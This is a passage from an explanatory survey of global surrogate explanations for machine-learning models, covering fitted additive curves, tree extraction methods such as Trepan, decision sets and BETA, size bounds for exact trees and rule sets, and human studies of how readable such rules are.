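Researchers usually judge explanations with other metrics, and Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them alongside their own. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling them, then counted how often each metric rated the intact version as better, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Metric | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
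|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the output changes in line with their attributions. It did about as well as the new metric. Infidelity also compares predicted and actual changes in the output, but for small random changes to the input. It usually gave the better score to the shuffled explanation. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity is sensitive to the size of the attributions, and shuffling leaves the sizes intact.

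Sparseness and complexity both give better scores to explanations that attribute most of a prediction to a few features. They gave the damaged version the better score about two-thirds of the time, because noise tends to inflate one feature's attribution relative to the others. Measuring concentration can be useful because short explanations are easier to read, but a better score on these metrics is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

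Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It did well here, probably because noise makes the curves jagged. But relying on it alone would be unwise, because an explanation that was the same for every input would get a perfect score. The test may also favour the R² metric somewhat, since it damaged the same curves that the predictor is built from.

### Fitting an additive surrogate directly

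Averaging local explanations is an indirect way to get one curve per feature. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) instead trained a GAM to imitate the primary model. This is the general recipe for surrogates, with sums of curves as the readable models. They built the curves from either small trees or splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The primary models were neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives the typical error in reproducing each network's outputs, so lower is better.

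| Data set | Fitted (trees) | Fitted (splines) | Averaged SHAP | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loans | 1.74 | 1.71 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
| Telescope | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Credit | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The fitted surrogates in the table did best on every data set, as expected, because training minimised this error. On the loan data, averaging SHAP values nearly tripled the error.

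The fitted curves also revealed real features of the networks. In one experiment, a network was trained on medical data in which measurements such as breathing rate had been grouped into ranges. The surrogate was given only the ungrouped measurements, but its curves still had steps at the edges of the ranges. In another experiment, the researchers tracked the curves as a network overfitted, meaning that it learned patterns peculiar to its training data. The curves mainly grew taller, because the network became too confident, although the researchers had expected them to become bumpier.

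More recent software also fits interactions. The R package midr (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) uses least squares to find the best combination of one-feature curves and two-feature terms. It reports the fraction of variation in the primary model's predictions that the surrogate leaves unexplained, so users can check its fidelity directly. For a neural network with ten features, a surrogate with ten curves and 45 two-feature terms left 0.1% unexplained on the training data and 0.5% on new data. With the settings in the paper's speed test, 16 features require 3,400 parameters, and by the same formula 100 features would require about 126,000.

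### What correlated features do to the curves

Fitting the surrogate directly avoids one problem with correlated features. Asashiba and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on data in which two features were nearly equal. The networks' predictions agreed where there were data but differed elsewhere. Partial dependence runs each network on combinations of feature values that were absent from the training data, so its curves varied a lot between networks and differed from the true effects. The curves from midr and ALE stayed close to the true effects in all 50 trials.

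But a good fit doesn't determine how two correlated features should share an effect. If c always equals a in the small model, any division of a's effect between them fits equally well. In a tie like this, midr chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared effects, which divides the effect equally. The curves for a and c would each rise by 3.5, although switching a raises the output by 7 on average and switching c has no effect. Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ in the same way.

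The effect can spread even when the features are not exact copies. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, doubled the number of bicycle rentals in their data whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, and then trained a new neural network. The surrogate's curve for temperature had a bump in that range, as expected. Its curve for "feeling temperature", a separate feature whose correlation with temperature was 0.988, had one too. The experiment doesn't show whether the surrogate spread the effect or the network itself had learned to use both features. Either way, anyone reading one of these curves needs to look at the other as well.

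## How do decision trees and decision sets imitate a whole model?

One-feature curves leave out interactions. Trees and rules can represent them directly, because one path or one rule can test several features together.

The simplest way to build a tree surrogate is to train an ordinary tree learner on the primary model's outputs for the training data. But the number of examples at each node shrinks as the tree gets deeper. If each question divides the examples in half, 800 examples leave only 25 at each node after five questions, which is too few to choose the next question reliably. The better methods for building trees get around this by having the primary model label as many new inputs as they need.

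### Trepan

Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the 1990s to imitate neural networks, first uses the network to label the training examples. It then grows a decision tree one node at a time. At each node, it adds new inputs to the training examples there until it has at least 1,000 in total. Every new input must satisfy the conditions on the path to that node. If the path is "over 50" and "smoker", Trepan draws random values for the other features, so every new input it sends to the network describes a smoker over 50.

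Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. Trepan instead expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose that 40% of inputs reach one node, with a fidelity of 0.9, and 10% reach another, with a fidelity of 0.5. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so Trepan expands the second node, where there is slightly more disagreement to remove.

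Trepan makes a node a leaf once there is 95% confidence that the network assigns the same class to at least 95% of the inputs reaching it. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes (nodes with a question) in the experiments.

Trepan's splits can also be more complex than usual. An *m-of-n split* tests whether at least m of n conditions hold, for example whether a patient has at least three of five symptoms. An ordinary tree needs 19 internal nodes and 20 leaves to express that three-of-five test. To find such a split, Trepan starts with the best single condition and keeps adding others, with or without raising m, as long as the split improves.

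Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard method that learned from the true labels. Each node in a C4.5 tree has one condition.

| Task | Features | Trepan's fidelity | C4.5 nodes | Trepan nodes | Trepan conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Congressional voting | 15 | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
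| Promoters | 57 | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |

The most striking result was on the protein-coding task, which is to recognise stretches of DNA that code for proteins. Trepan's tree had 10 internal nodes, while C4.5's had 155. This was partly because only Trepan had a size limit, and partly because it packed several conditions into one node. Even so, Trepan's tree had fewer than a quarter as many conditions and was slightly more accurate, at 91.4% compared with 90.3%. On the other three tasks, Trepan's trees had fewer nodes but more conditions than C4.5's, so they were not clearly easier to read.

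Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Imitating a network likely worked better than learning from the original data because the network can label as many examples as the tree needs, and its labels are probably less noisy than the original ones.

Trepan draws each feature of a new input separately from that feature's own distribution, which produces the same unrealistic combinations as the marginal value function for Shapley values. It may therefore use some of its few queries on inputs that never occur.

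### Sampling more realistic inputs

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also sample new inputs along each path, but they first fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data. The features are independent within each component, but not in the mixture as a whole. If one component describes tall, heavy people and another describes short, light ones, the method will seldom generate someone who is 195 cm tall and weighs 45 kg.

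For each leaf, the algorithm draws a fixed number of inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to it, labels them with the primary model, and looks for the question that best separates the labels. It then splits the leaf where a split helps most, giving more weight to leaves that more inputs reach, and repeats until the tree has the chosen size. Because it samples directly from each leaf's region, a deep leaf gets as many examples as a shallow one. An older method, the "born-again trees" of Breiman and Shang, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't fit the path. If one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, this method discards on average 999 samples for each one it keeps.

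Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the *exact greedy tree*, which is the tree the algorithm would build with unlimited samples. This removes the error due to limited data, but the exact greedy tree may itself be a poor imitation. If the primary model is exclusive-or and its two inputs are fair coin flips, neither feature separates the labels on its own. With unlimited samples the algorithm would therefore stop at a single leaf, although a tree with four leaves is exact. (The theorem's assumptions exclude perfect ties like this one.)

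In tests on 12 combinations of a data set and a primary model, the extracted trees were always more faithful than those of CART, a standard method that generates no new inputs, but the gain was often small. On the six classification problems, the F₁ score (1 means perfect agreement) was 0.003 to 0.082 higher. The largest gain, from 0.818 to 0.900, was for a random forest trained on only 97 prostate-cancer cases, where extra inputs should be most useful.

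The trees were also more stable than born-again trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same question at the same position. The share was 52% with 2,000 samples, compared with 22% for born-again trees, and 67% with 20,000 samples, compared with 25%. Even with the larger sample, about a third of the questions differed between two trees, so the exact wording of any one question deserves little weight.

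### What a tree revealed about a diabetes model

In a longer paper by the same researchers, Bastani, Bastani and Kim's *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, three physicians read the tree. They found that among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted a high risk of diabetes by default but a low risk for those who also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or certain other complaints. The physicians knew of no reason why these complaints would protect anyone from diabetes.

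They suggested that patients with more diagnoses had seen a doctor more recently, and that the doctor had probably advised them on how to avoid diabetes. Bastani and colleagues checked this against the records of 9,370 patients from other providers. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no visits in the past year were more likely to have diabetes than those with one visit. Using the model could therefore do harm by ending preventive care for patients whose risk was low only because they had received it.

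A ranking of features would probably have missed this pattern, because none of the features in that part of the tree was among the forest's top 40 by a standard importance score. Abdominal pain was almost uncorrelated with high risk across all patients (0.008) but negatively correlated with it within the subgroup (−0.098). The researchers also confirmed that the pattern was in the data and the forest, not just in the tree, a check that any surprising finding from a surrogate needs.

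### Turning a forest into one exact tree

When the primary model is made of trees, sampling isn't necessary. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, convert a random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same class for every possible input.

Their method starts from the thresholds that appear anywhere in the forest. If the forest splits age at 40 and 60 and income at 30,000, these thresholds divide the inputs into six cells, and the forest's prediction is constant within each cell. The new tree therefore never needs any other threshold. For a box-shaped region R made up of such cells, the smallest possible depth is

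depth(R) = 0 if every cell in R has the same class, and otherwise
depth(R) = min over all splits of [1 + max(depth(left part), depth(right part))].

The algorithm works through this formula and stores the answer for each region so it never solves the same one twice. A region can't need a deeper tree than a region that contains it, so the algorithm can also skip many splits. The problem is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and in the experiments the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

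Those experiments used small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table shows the number of leaves, averaged over ten forests per data set.

| Data set | Features | Forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12 | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
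| FICO (credit) | 17 | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 8 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 7 | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |

On three of the six data sets, even the exact tree with the fewest leaves is too large to read. Many of its leaves cover inputs that don't occur. For example, a forest gives some prediction for a pregnant man, and an exact copy has to reproduce it. Vidal and colleagues therefore prune every split that has no training examples on one side, which reduces the average number of leaves from 567 to 33.

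The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training example, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on other inputs. Pruning had little effect on accuracy, which fell from 95.3% to 94.6% on new breast-cancer cases, rose from 74.6% to 75.0% on the Pima data, and did not change on the other four data sets. Still, the changes show that the pruned tree and the forest sometimes disagree about new patients.

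For larger problems, Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that is still exact but no longer finds the smallest tree. It picks each split from a sample of 1,000 cells. When all the sampled cells have the same class, a solver either proves that the whole region has that class or finds a counterexample. On the breast-cancer forests, this version took about one second instead of 23 minutes but produced trees with 48% more leaves.

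Vidal and Ferry describe more recent methods that keep several trees instead of merging them into one. These methods remove as many trees as possible and reweight the rest so that no prediction changes. Two versions from 2026 preserve predictions only on plausible inputs, which lets them remove more trees. Several trees are harder to read than one small tree, so these methods are more useful for saving computation than for explanation.

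### Learning a decision set

Every rule in a decision tree begins with the same test. Rules in a decision set don't have to, so they can overlap or leave some inputs uncovered. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method for learning decision sets to limit both problems.

It first collects candidate conditions with Apriori, an algorithm that finds combinations occurring in at least a given share of the data, here 1%. Apriori is fast because a combination such as "smoker and over 60" can't be common unless "smoker" and "over 60" are each common, so it can discard rare conditions early. The method then chooses the set of rules R that maximises

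λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R).

The first two terms reward sets with few rules and short rules. The next two penalise overlap, one between rules that predict the same class and the other between rules that predict different classes. The fifth rewards having at least one rule for every class, so that rare diseases are not left out. For accuracy, the sixth rewards rules that cover few examples of the wrong class, and the seventh rewards sets that cover as many examples as possible with a correct rule. The weights λ determine how much each term counts.

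Finding the best set is NP-hard, but every term in the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a rule to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller part of that set. For such objectives, a known search method guarantees an expected score of at least about two-fifths of the best possible one. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the objective gives a high score even to a set with no rules, since it keeps every term positive by subtracting each penalty from its largest possible value. With 1,000 examples, 100 candidate combinations and equal weights, the empty set already gets more than 99.9% of the maximum. Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from experiments.

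On the records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases, the method produced 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions each. CN2, an older method for learning rule sets, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8. The shorter rules were somewhat less accurate, with an AUC of 0.612, compared with 0.648 for CN2 and 0.639 for a random forest. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the two terms that reward brevity, the AUC rose to 0.636 and the rules became twice as long. When they removed the term for covering every class, the set no longer included a rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer.

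### Two-level rules that imitate a model

These decision sets learn from true outcomes, but BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), a method by Lakkaraju, Caruana and two co-authors, adapts them to imitate a primary model. It arranges the rules in two levels. The outer level describes a group, such as women over 50, and the inner rules describe how the model behaves within that group, for example "if she smokes and has had depression before, then depressed". The papers call these groups neighbourhoods or subspaces.

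The objective has five terms. *Disagreement* counts, for each rule, the inputs it covers that the primary model labels differently. An empty set of rules has no disagreement, so the objective also includes *coverage*, the number of inputs that at least one rule covers. *Rule overlap* counts the inputs that two rules both cover. The fourth term counts the conditions in the explanation. The fifth counts features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule, since readers can tell the two levels apart more easily if they use different features.

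The small model shows how these terms compete. Call its output "high" if it is 20 or more, which happens only when a and b are both 1. The rule "if a = 1, then high" covers four of the eight inputs and is wrong about two of them. A better explanation has three rules:

- if a = 1 and b = 1, then high
- if a = 0, then low
- if b = 0, then low

These rules use four conditions and cover every input without disagreement, but the last two overlap on the two inputs where a and b are both 0. Changing the last rule to "if a = 1 and b = 0, then low" removes the overlap but adds a fifth condition, so the weights determine which version the reader sees.

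BETA also sets hard limits on the number of rules, the length of any condition and the number of groups. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of the method, called MUSE, and limits it to 20 rules, seven conditions at either level of a rule and five groups. The search starts with the single best rule, then deletes or exchanges rules while this improves the score enough. It guarantees about a fifth of the best possible score, but this guarantee means little for the reason given earlier.

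Users can also choose the features for the outer level. For example, a doctor interested in exercise and smoking gets a separate set of rules for each combination of the two that the method selects. The only change to the method is that candidates for the outer conditions are restricted to the chosen features.

The main test of BETA used the records of about 33,000 people and a five-layer neural network that predicted whether each person was depressed. With five groups, BETA matched the network's predictions for about 85% of people, while LIME needed about 20 local models to do as well. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of people, and only 1% to 2% fell under more than one rule, so the default label and tie-breaking mattered much less than in the earlier decision sets.

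At 85% agreement, the explanation's label differs from the network's for about 5,000 of the 33,000 people. The significance of that figure also depends on how often the network predicts each label. If the network called 85% of people healthy, the single rule "everyone is healthy" would agree with it just as often. The rules were not always short, either. In one comparison, BETA needed an average of ten conditions per rule to reach 85%, though the other methods needed at least 20. In the 2019 paper, the agreement for rules of that length is about 80%.

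### How well people read trees and rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their first decision sets on 47 students in a data-mining course. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list learned from the medical records, wrote a description of the patients with each of two diseases, and answered ten true-or-false questions. A typical question was whether knowing that a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness is enough to be sure of lung cancer.

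| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |

Students given the decision list often forgot to account for the earlier rules. The difference in descriptions is too large to dismiss, but the marking may have favoured decision sets. A correct description had to explain all the rules for a disease, and the published guidelines do not mention the default label or the tie-breaking rule. A student could describe every rule correctly and still be wrong about patients who fit no rule or more than one.

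The study of BETA had 33 participants, who each answered five questions about the network that predicted depression. Those who saw BETA's rules got 94.5% right and took an average of 160 seconds per question. Those who saw ordinary decision sets got 89.2% right and took 231 seconds, and those who saw decision lists got 83.7% right and took 369 seconds. If the three groups were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, so BETA's lead in accuracy over ordinary decision sets amounts to about three answers, and the difference in time is more convincing.

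Another 11 people answered the same questions using rules built around the features in each question. They got 98.3% right in an average of 78 seconds. This shows that a tailored explanation helps someone who already knows what to ask, but it would not help a person find a problem nobody had thought of, like the one the physicians found with the diabetes tree.

Bastani and colleagues compared trees with rules in a study of 46 graduate students who knew some machine learning. For the diabetes model, the students answered more accurately with a 31-node tree than with a much shorter decision list. Asked which parts of the explanation apply to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. The researchers could not include a decision set for this model because the software for learning one did not scale to the several hundred features in the data. On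 a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, they found no significant difference between a tree and a decision set.

All these scores measure how well people understood the surrogate, but someone can read a surrogate perfectly and still be wrong about the primary model. Bastani and colleagues checked for this by using the random forest to work out the correct answers to four of their diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions, and the decision list's matched on three.

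## Why do trees and rule sets become hard to read as inputs multiply?

Students read the diabetes tree in Bastani and colleagues' study well, but it had only 31 nodes. Surrogates for models with many inputs are often far larger, and size is only one reason they are hard to read. A good small surrogate may exist but be too hard to find. Some kinds of rule slow readers down more than others. Even in a tiny tree, a question about a single raw input, such as one pixel of an image, may mean nothing to a reader.

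### The size of a majority vote

Suppose the primary model takes a majority vote of n yes-or-no features, where n is odd. It outputs "yes" if at least k = (n + 1)/2 of them are yes. A linear model copies it exactly by giving each feature a weight of 1 and using k as the threshold.

A decision tree can keep count only by branching. It asks about one feature at a time and can stop once k answers agree. With five features, k is 3. One path reaches "yes" after three questions, all answered yes. Three paths reach it after four questions, because the single "no" can be the first, second or third answer. Six paths reach it after five questions, because the two "no" answers can fall anywhere among the first four. That makes ten leaves for "yes" and, by symmetry, ten for "no". In general, the number of "yes" leaves is

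C(k − 1, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(2k − 2, k − 1) = C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n features. The whole tree has twice as many.

Reordering the questions can't make the tree smaller. If an input has exactly k "yes" features, the path to its leaf must check all k of them. Otherwise, changing an unchecked one to "no" would reverse the vote without changing the leaf. Two inputs with different sets of k "yes" features therefore can't share a leaf. There are C(n, k) such sets, so the tree needs at least that many "yes" leaves, and the same argument applies to "no" leaves.

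It applies to rules too. If "no" is the default answer, every input with exactly k yes features needs its own rule, which lists those k features. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit this result to Quine (1954). They add that majority is the worst case among monotone functions, in which changing a feature from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no.

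| Features | Weights in a linear model | Leaves in an exact tree | Rules in an exact rule set | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 11 | 11 | 924 | 462 | 6 |
| 21 | 21 | 705,432 | 352,716 | 11 |

Even a single prediction is hard to explain with the largest of these trees, because the path to a leaf has between 11 and 21 questions.

### How much smaller a surrogate can be if it makes errors

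A surrogate doesn't have to be exact, so one simple way to shrink the tree for the 21-feature vote is to take the majority of only some features. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree for the majority of five features agrees with the full vote 67% of the time and needs 20 leaves. A tree for the majority of 11 features agrees 77% of the time and needs 924 leaves. These may not be the best trees of their size, but they show how slowly fidelity can improve as the tree grows when every feature matters equally.

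*Approximation by DNF* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2007) proves that, for any fixed error rate below one half, about 2^(c√n) rules are enough to imitate a majority vote over n features, where c is a constant that depends on the error rate. It also proves that this is the smallest possible size, apart from the value of c. Going from 100 features to 400 therefore doubles the exponent, whereas for an exact rule set it roughly quadruples. The approximate rule set is far smaller than the exact one, but its size still grows faster than any power of n. The result assumes that all combinations of features are equally likely, which makes close votes common. If most votes in the real data are lopsided, a much smaller rule set might be enough.

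Allowing errors shrinks the rule set less for some other functions. Consider a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of its features are yes. With 20 features, an exact rule set needs 524,288 rules. By Blais and Tan's results, 65,536 rules are enough if the surrogate may be wrong on 10% of inputs, but at least one of them must have 16 or more conditions. O'Donnell and Wimmer also found a monotone function that is much harder to approximate than majority. With n features and a 1% error rate, its rule sets grow at least as fast as 2^(cn/log n), where c is a positive constant.

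A more recent result sounds more encouraging. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a tree must be to approximate a given yes-or-no function, if it may ask only questions from a given class. They assumed that the class has finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible it is, and proved that exactly one of three things is true:

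- for some distributions of the inputs, no tree can get arbitrarily close to the function
- trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits how deep they must be
- one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy

One example is a function that separates points inside a disk from points outside it. A tree that splits only on horizontal position can't do this. If the tree can split along any straight line, it can get as close as desired, but it has to be deeper when the data crowd around the edge of the disk. If there is a gap around the disk with no data in it, the outline of a polygon with a fixed number of sides fits inside the gap, so a fixed depth is enough.

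However, the fixed depth depends on the function, so the theorem doesn't show how depth grows with the number of features. Every function of 21 yes-or-no features belongs to the third case, because testing all 21 features is enough to determine its output. A tree of that depth can have more than two million leaves.

The proof also shows how a shallow tree can become enormous. It combines a fixed number of small trees by majority vote and turns the vote into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each step adds the new tree's depth but multiplies the number of leaves, so ten trees with eight leaves each could produce about a billion. The shallowest exact trees that Vidal and colleagues built from forests of this size were far smaller, with averages between 20 and 2,279 leaves, presumably because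 many combinations of leaves are impossible or lead to the same answer.

### Searching for good rules

Even when a faithful short rule set exists, a method has to find it among a very large number of possibilities. If each condition requires one of n features to be yes or no, there are C(n, j) · 2^j possible rules with exactly j conditions. With 20 features, there are 40 rules with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three.

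| Yes-or-no features | Possible rules with up to three conditions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9,920 |
| 100 | 1,313,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,331,336,000 |

Multiplying the number of features by ten multiplies the number of possible rules by about a thousand. The method must then choose a combination of these rules, and there are about 2.5 × 10³³ ways to choose ten rules from 9,920.

Many methods first list candidate rules that cover enough of the data, then choose from the list. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) tried Lakkaraju and colleagues' code for learning decision sets, which did not finish in a practical time with more than 1,000 candidates. Even when they kept only candidates that covered at least 5% of the examples, they could run the code on only seven of their 15 data sets. This is a limit of one program, but Bastani and colleagues ran into a similar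 problem with several hundred features.

Dash and colleagues generate candidate rules as needed instead of listing them all. Their method starts with a few rules and finds the best way to combine them, temporarily allowing fractions of a rule, which makes the problem much easier. The solution also shows, for each example, how much the result would improve if a new rule covered it. A second optimisation problem uses these values to build the rule that would help most. The method adds that rule and repeats until no new rule would help. It then chooses a final set of whole rules from those it has generated.

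On data sets with fewer than a couple of thousand examples and a few hundred yes-or-no features, this method can prove that a rule set is the best possible for the training data, or show how far from the best it might be. On larger data sets, it sets time limits and looks for each new rule in a random sample of the examples and, if necessary, of the features. Compared with three other recent methods, it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of the 15 data sets, but not on the two with the most features.

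### What slows readers down

Two studies measured which kinds of complexity make rule sets slow to use. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). Largely the same team recruited another 900 for a follow-up, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

Participants read rules about the foods that an imaginary alien likes in different situations, or about the drugs that treat its symptoms. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and they wrote the rules by hand to control each kind of complexity separately. The rule sets had between two and ten lines, and each line recommended two to five kinds of food or drug. Some rule sets introduced new concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as "coughing or checking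 the news", and another might list what the alien eats when it is windy. In other versions, the rule contained the same definition without naming it.

In the first study, participants checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. In the second, they also worked out a recommendation themselves and, in a separate task, decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

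| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, drugs | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| Repeating the relevant conditions once more | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

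New concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in all four experiments that tested them. Extra lines had a significant effect in three of four, while longer recommendations and repetition each had one in only one of four. So there is good evidence that new concepts slow readers the most. The evidence that extra lines slow readers more than repetition does is weaker, because the estimates for the drug rules in the second study show the reverse.

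The researchers had expected names to help, because a name lets people remember one thing instead of several. But naming the concepts also made the rule sets longer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the fuller report on the second study, describes a rule set with five concepts that had four lines when they were unnamed and nine when they were named. A familiar name might also have helped more than an arbitrary one like "windy". By using aliens, the researchers removed the background knowledge that normally makes a name useful.

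Lakkaraju and colleagues control the complexity of decision sets with an objective that penalises overlap between rules, which is related to repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest paying more attention to length and to how rules introduce new concepts.

The kind of question also mattered. In the experiments on size, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change to the input would matter than to work out a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth to a quarter as high. An auditor faces the harder kind of question when checking whether a different race would have changed a decision. Complexity had little effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed.

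The times probably underestimate the difficulty for most people. In the second study, the researchers excluded more than half of the recruits, nearly all for failing the practice questions. Nobody in either study read more than ten rules (plus any definitions), so the time needed for much longer rule sets is unknown. If every extra line still added one second, reading the 352,716 rules for the 21-feature vote would take about four days.

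In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, however, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) question the assumption that simpler rules are more interpretable, and focus on whether people find a rule plausible. A doctor might well believe a diagnosis based on three familiar symptoms more readily than an equally accurate one based on a single odd measurement. But a plausible rule isn't necessarily easy to apply, and a plausible surrogate can still be unfaithful to the primary model.

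### When the questions mean nothing

The columns of a table usually have meanings that a reader knows, such as income or age, but the inputs of an image model are pixels. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the first split in an ordinary tree might test whether the ninth pixel in the fourteenth row is dark. The result reveals almost nothing about which digit it is, and it could change if the digit moved slightly to one side. Even a tree with eight leaves would explain very little if all its splits were like this.

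In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried to get around this with *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each node of their trees computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it into a probability of going left or right. A tree trained to imitate a neural network recognised 96.8% of test digits, compared with 99.2% for the network. The weights at each node can be displayed as a picture. One node near the bottom of a tree separated 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where an 8 closes the gaps in a 3. Nodes near the top are harder to interpret because they have to separate many digits at once. With 784 weights at every node, these trees are readable only to the extent that the pictures are.

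### Does the number of inputs matter by itself?

The small model's four-leaf tree would still be exact if we added 10,000 features that, like c, have no effect on the output. A model that uses only three of its 10,000 yes-or-no inputs has an exact tree with at most eight leaves. The size of the tree depends on the features the model uses and how they act together.

A model that uses many features can still have a small tree. With 21 yes-or-no features, a model that answers yes only when all of them are yes needs just 22 leaves, because a single no settles the answer. A majority vote needs 705,432 leaves. A model that answers yes when an odd number of features are yes needs 2,097,152, because the tree must check every feature before it can answer.

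The rule sets that Dash and colleagues learned also varied in size for reasons other than the number of inputs. They measured complexity as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions. These rule sets predict true outcomes rather than imitate another model, but the comparison is still useful.

| Data set | Original features | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 22 | 17.8 | 100% |
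| Telescope signals | 10 | 93.0 | 85.3% |

The telescope data have fewer than half as many features, but their rule set is about five times as complex and much less accurate. One reason may be that the telescope features are continuous measurements, so the rules have to combine many thresholds to follow a smooth boundary.

Irrelevant features make the relevant ones harder to find. Suppose a tree learner has 25 examples left at a node and 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features to choose from. On average, between one and two of those features will by chance match the labels, or their exact opposite, on at least 22 of the 25 examples. The learner could easily choose one of them over a feature the primary model uses. With 1,000 examples, the best irrelevant feature would match on only about 56% of the examples.

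This supports Craven and Shavlik's claim that Trepan scales well to problems with many inputs, because each of its nodes has at least 1,000 examples. But their experiments don't test the claim very far, since the largest task had only 64 features.

A neural network usually gives at least a little weight to nearly all of its inputs, so a tree that reproduces it exactly would rarely be small. How well a small tree can approximate the network depends on how much of the output the inputs with little weight account for together.

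### Asking for m of n conditions

Trepan's trees can test whether at least m of n conditions hold, so they can represent the 21-feature vote with one test and two leaves.

This works because every feature has the same weight. Suppose one feature counts as three votes and the other 20 as one vote each. The tree's first question can be whether the heavy feature is yes. If it is, the next question is whether at least 9 of the others are yes, and if it isn't, whether at least 12 are. The whole tree has three questions, so it is still easy to read. But if ten of the features each have a different weight, the tree may have to separate up to 1,024 combinations of their values before it can count the rest. A linear model would need only one weight per feature.

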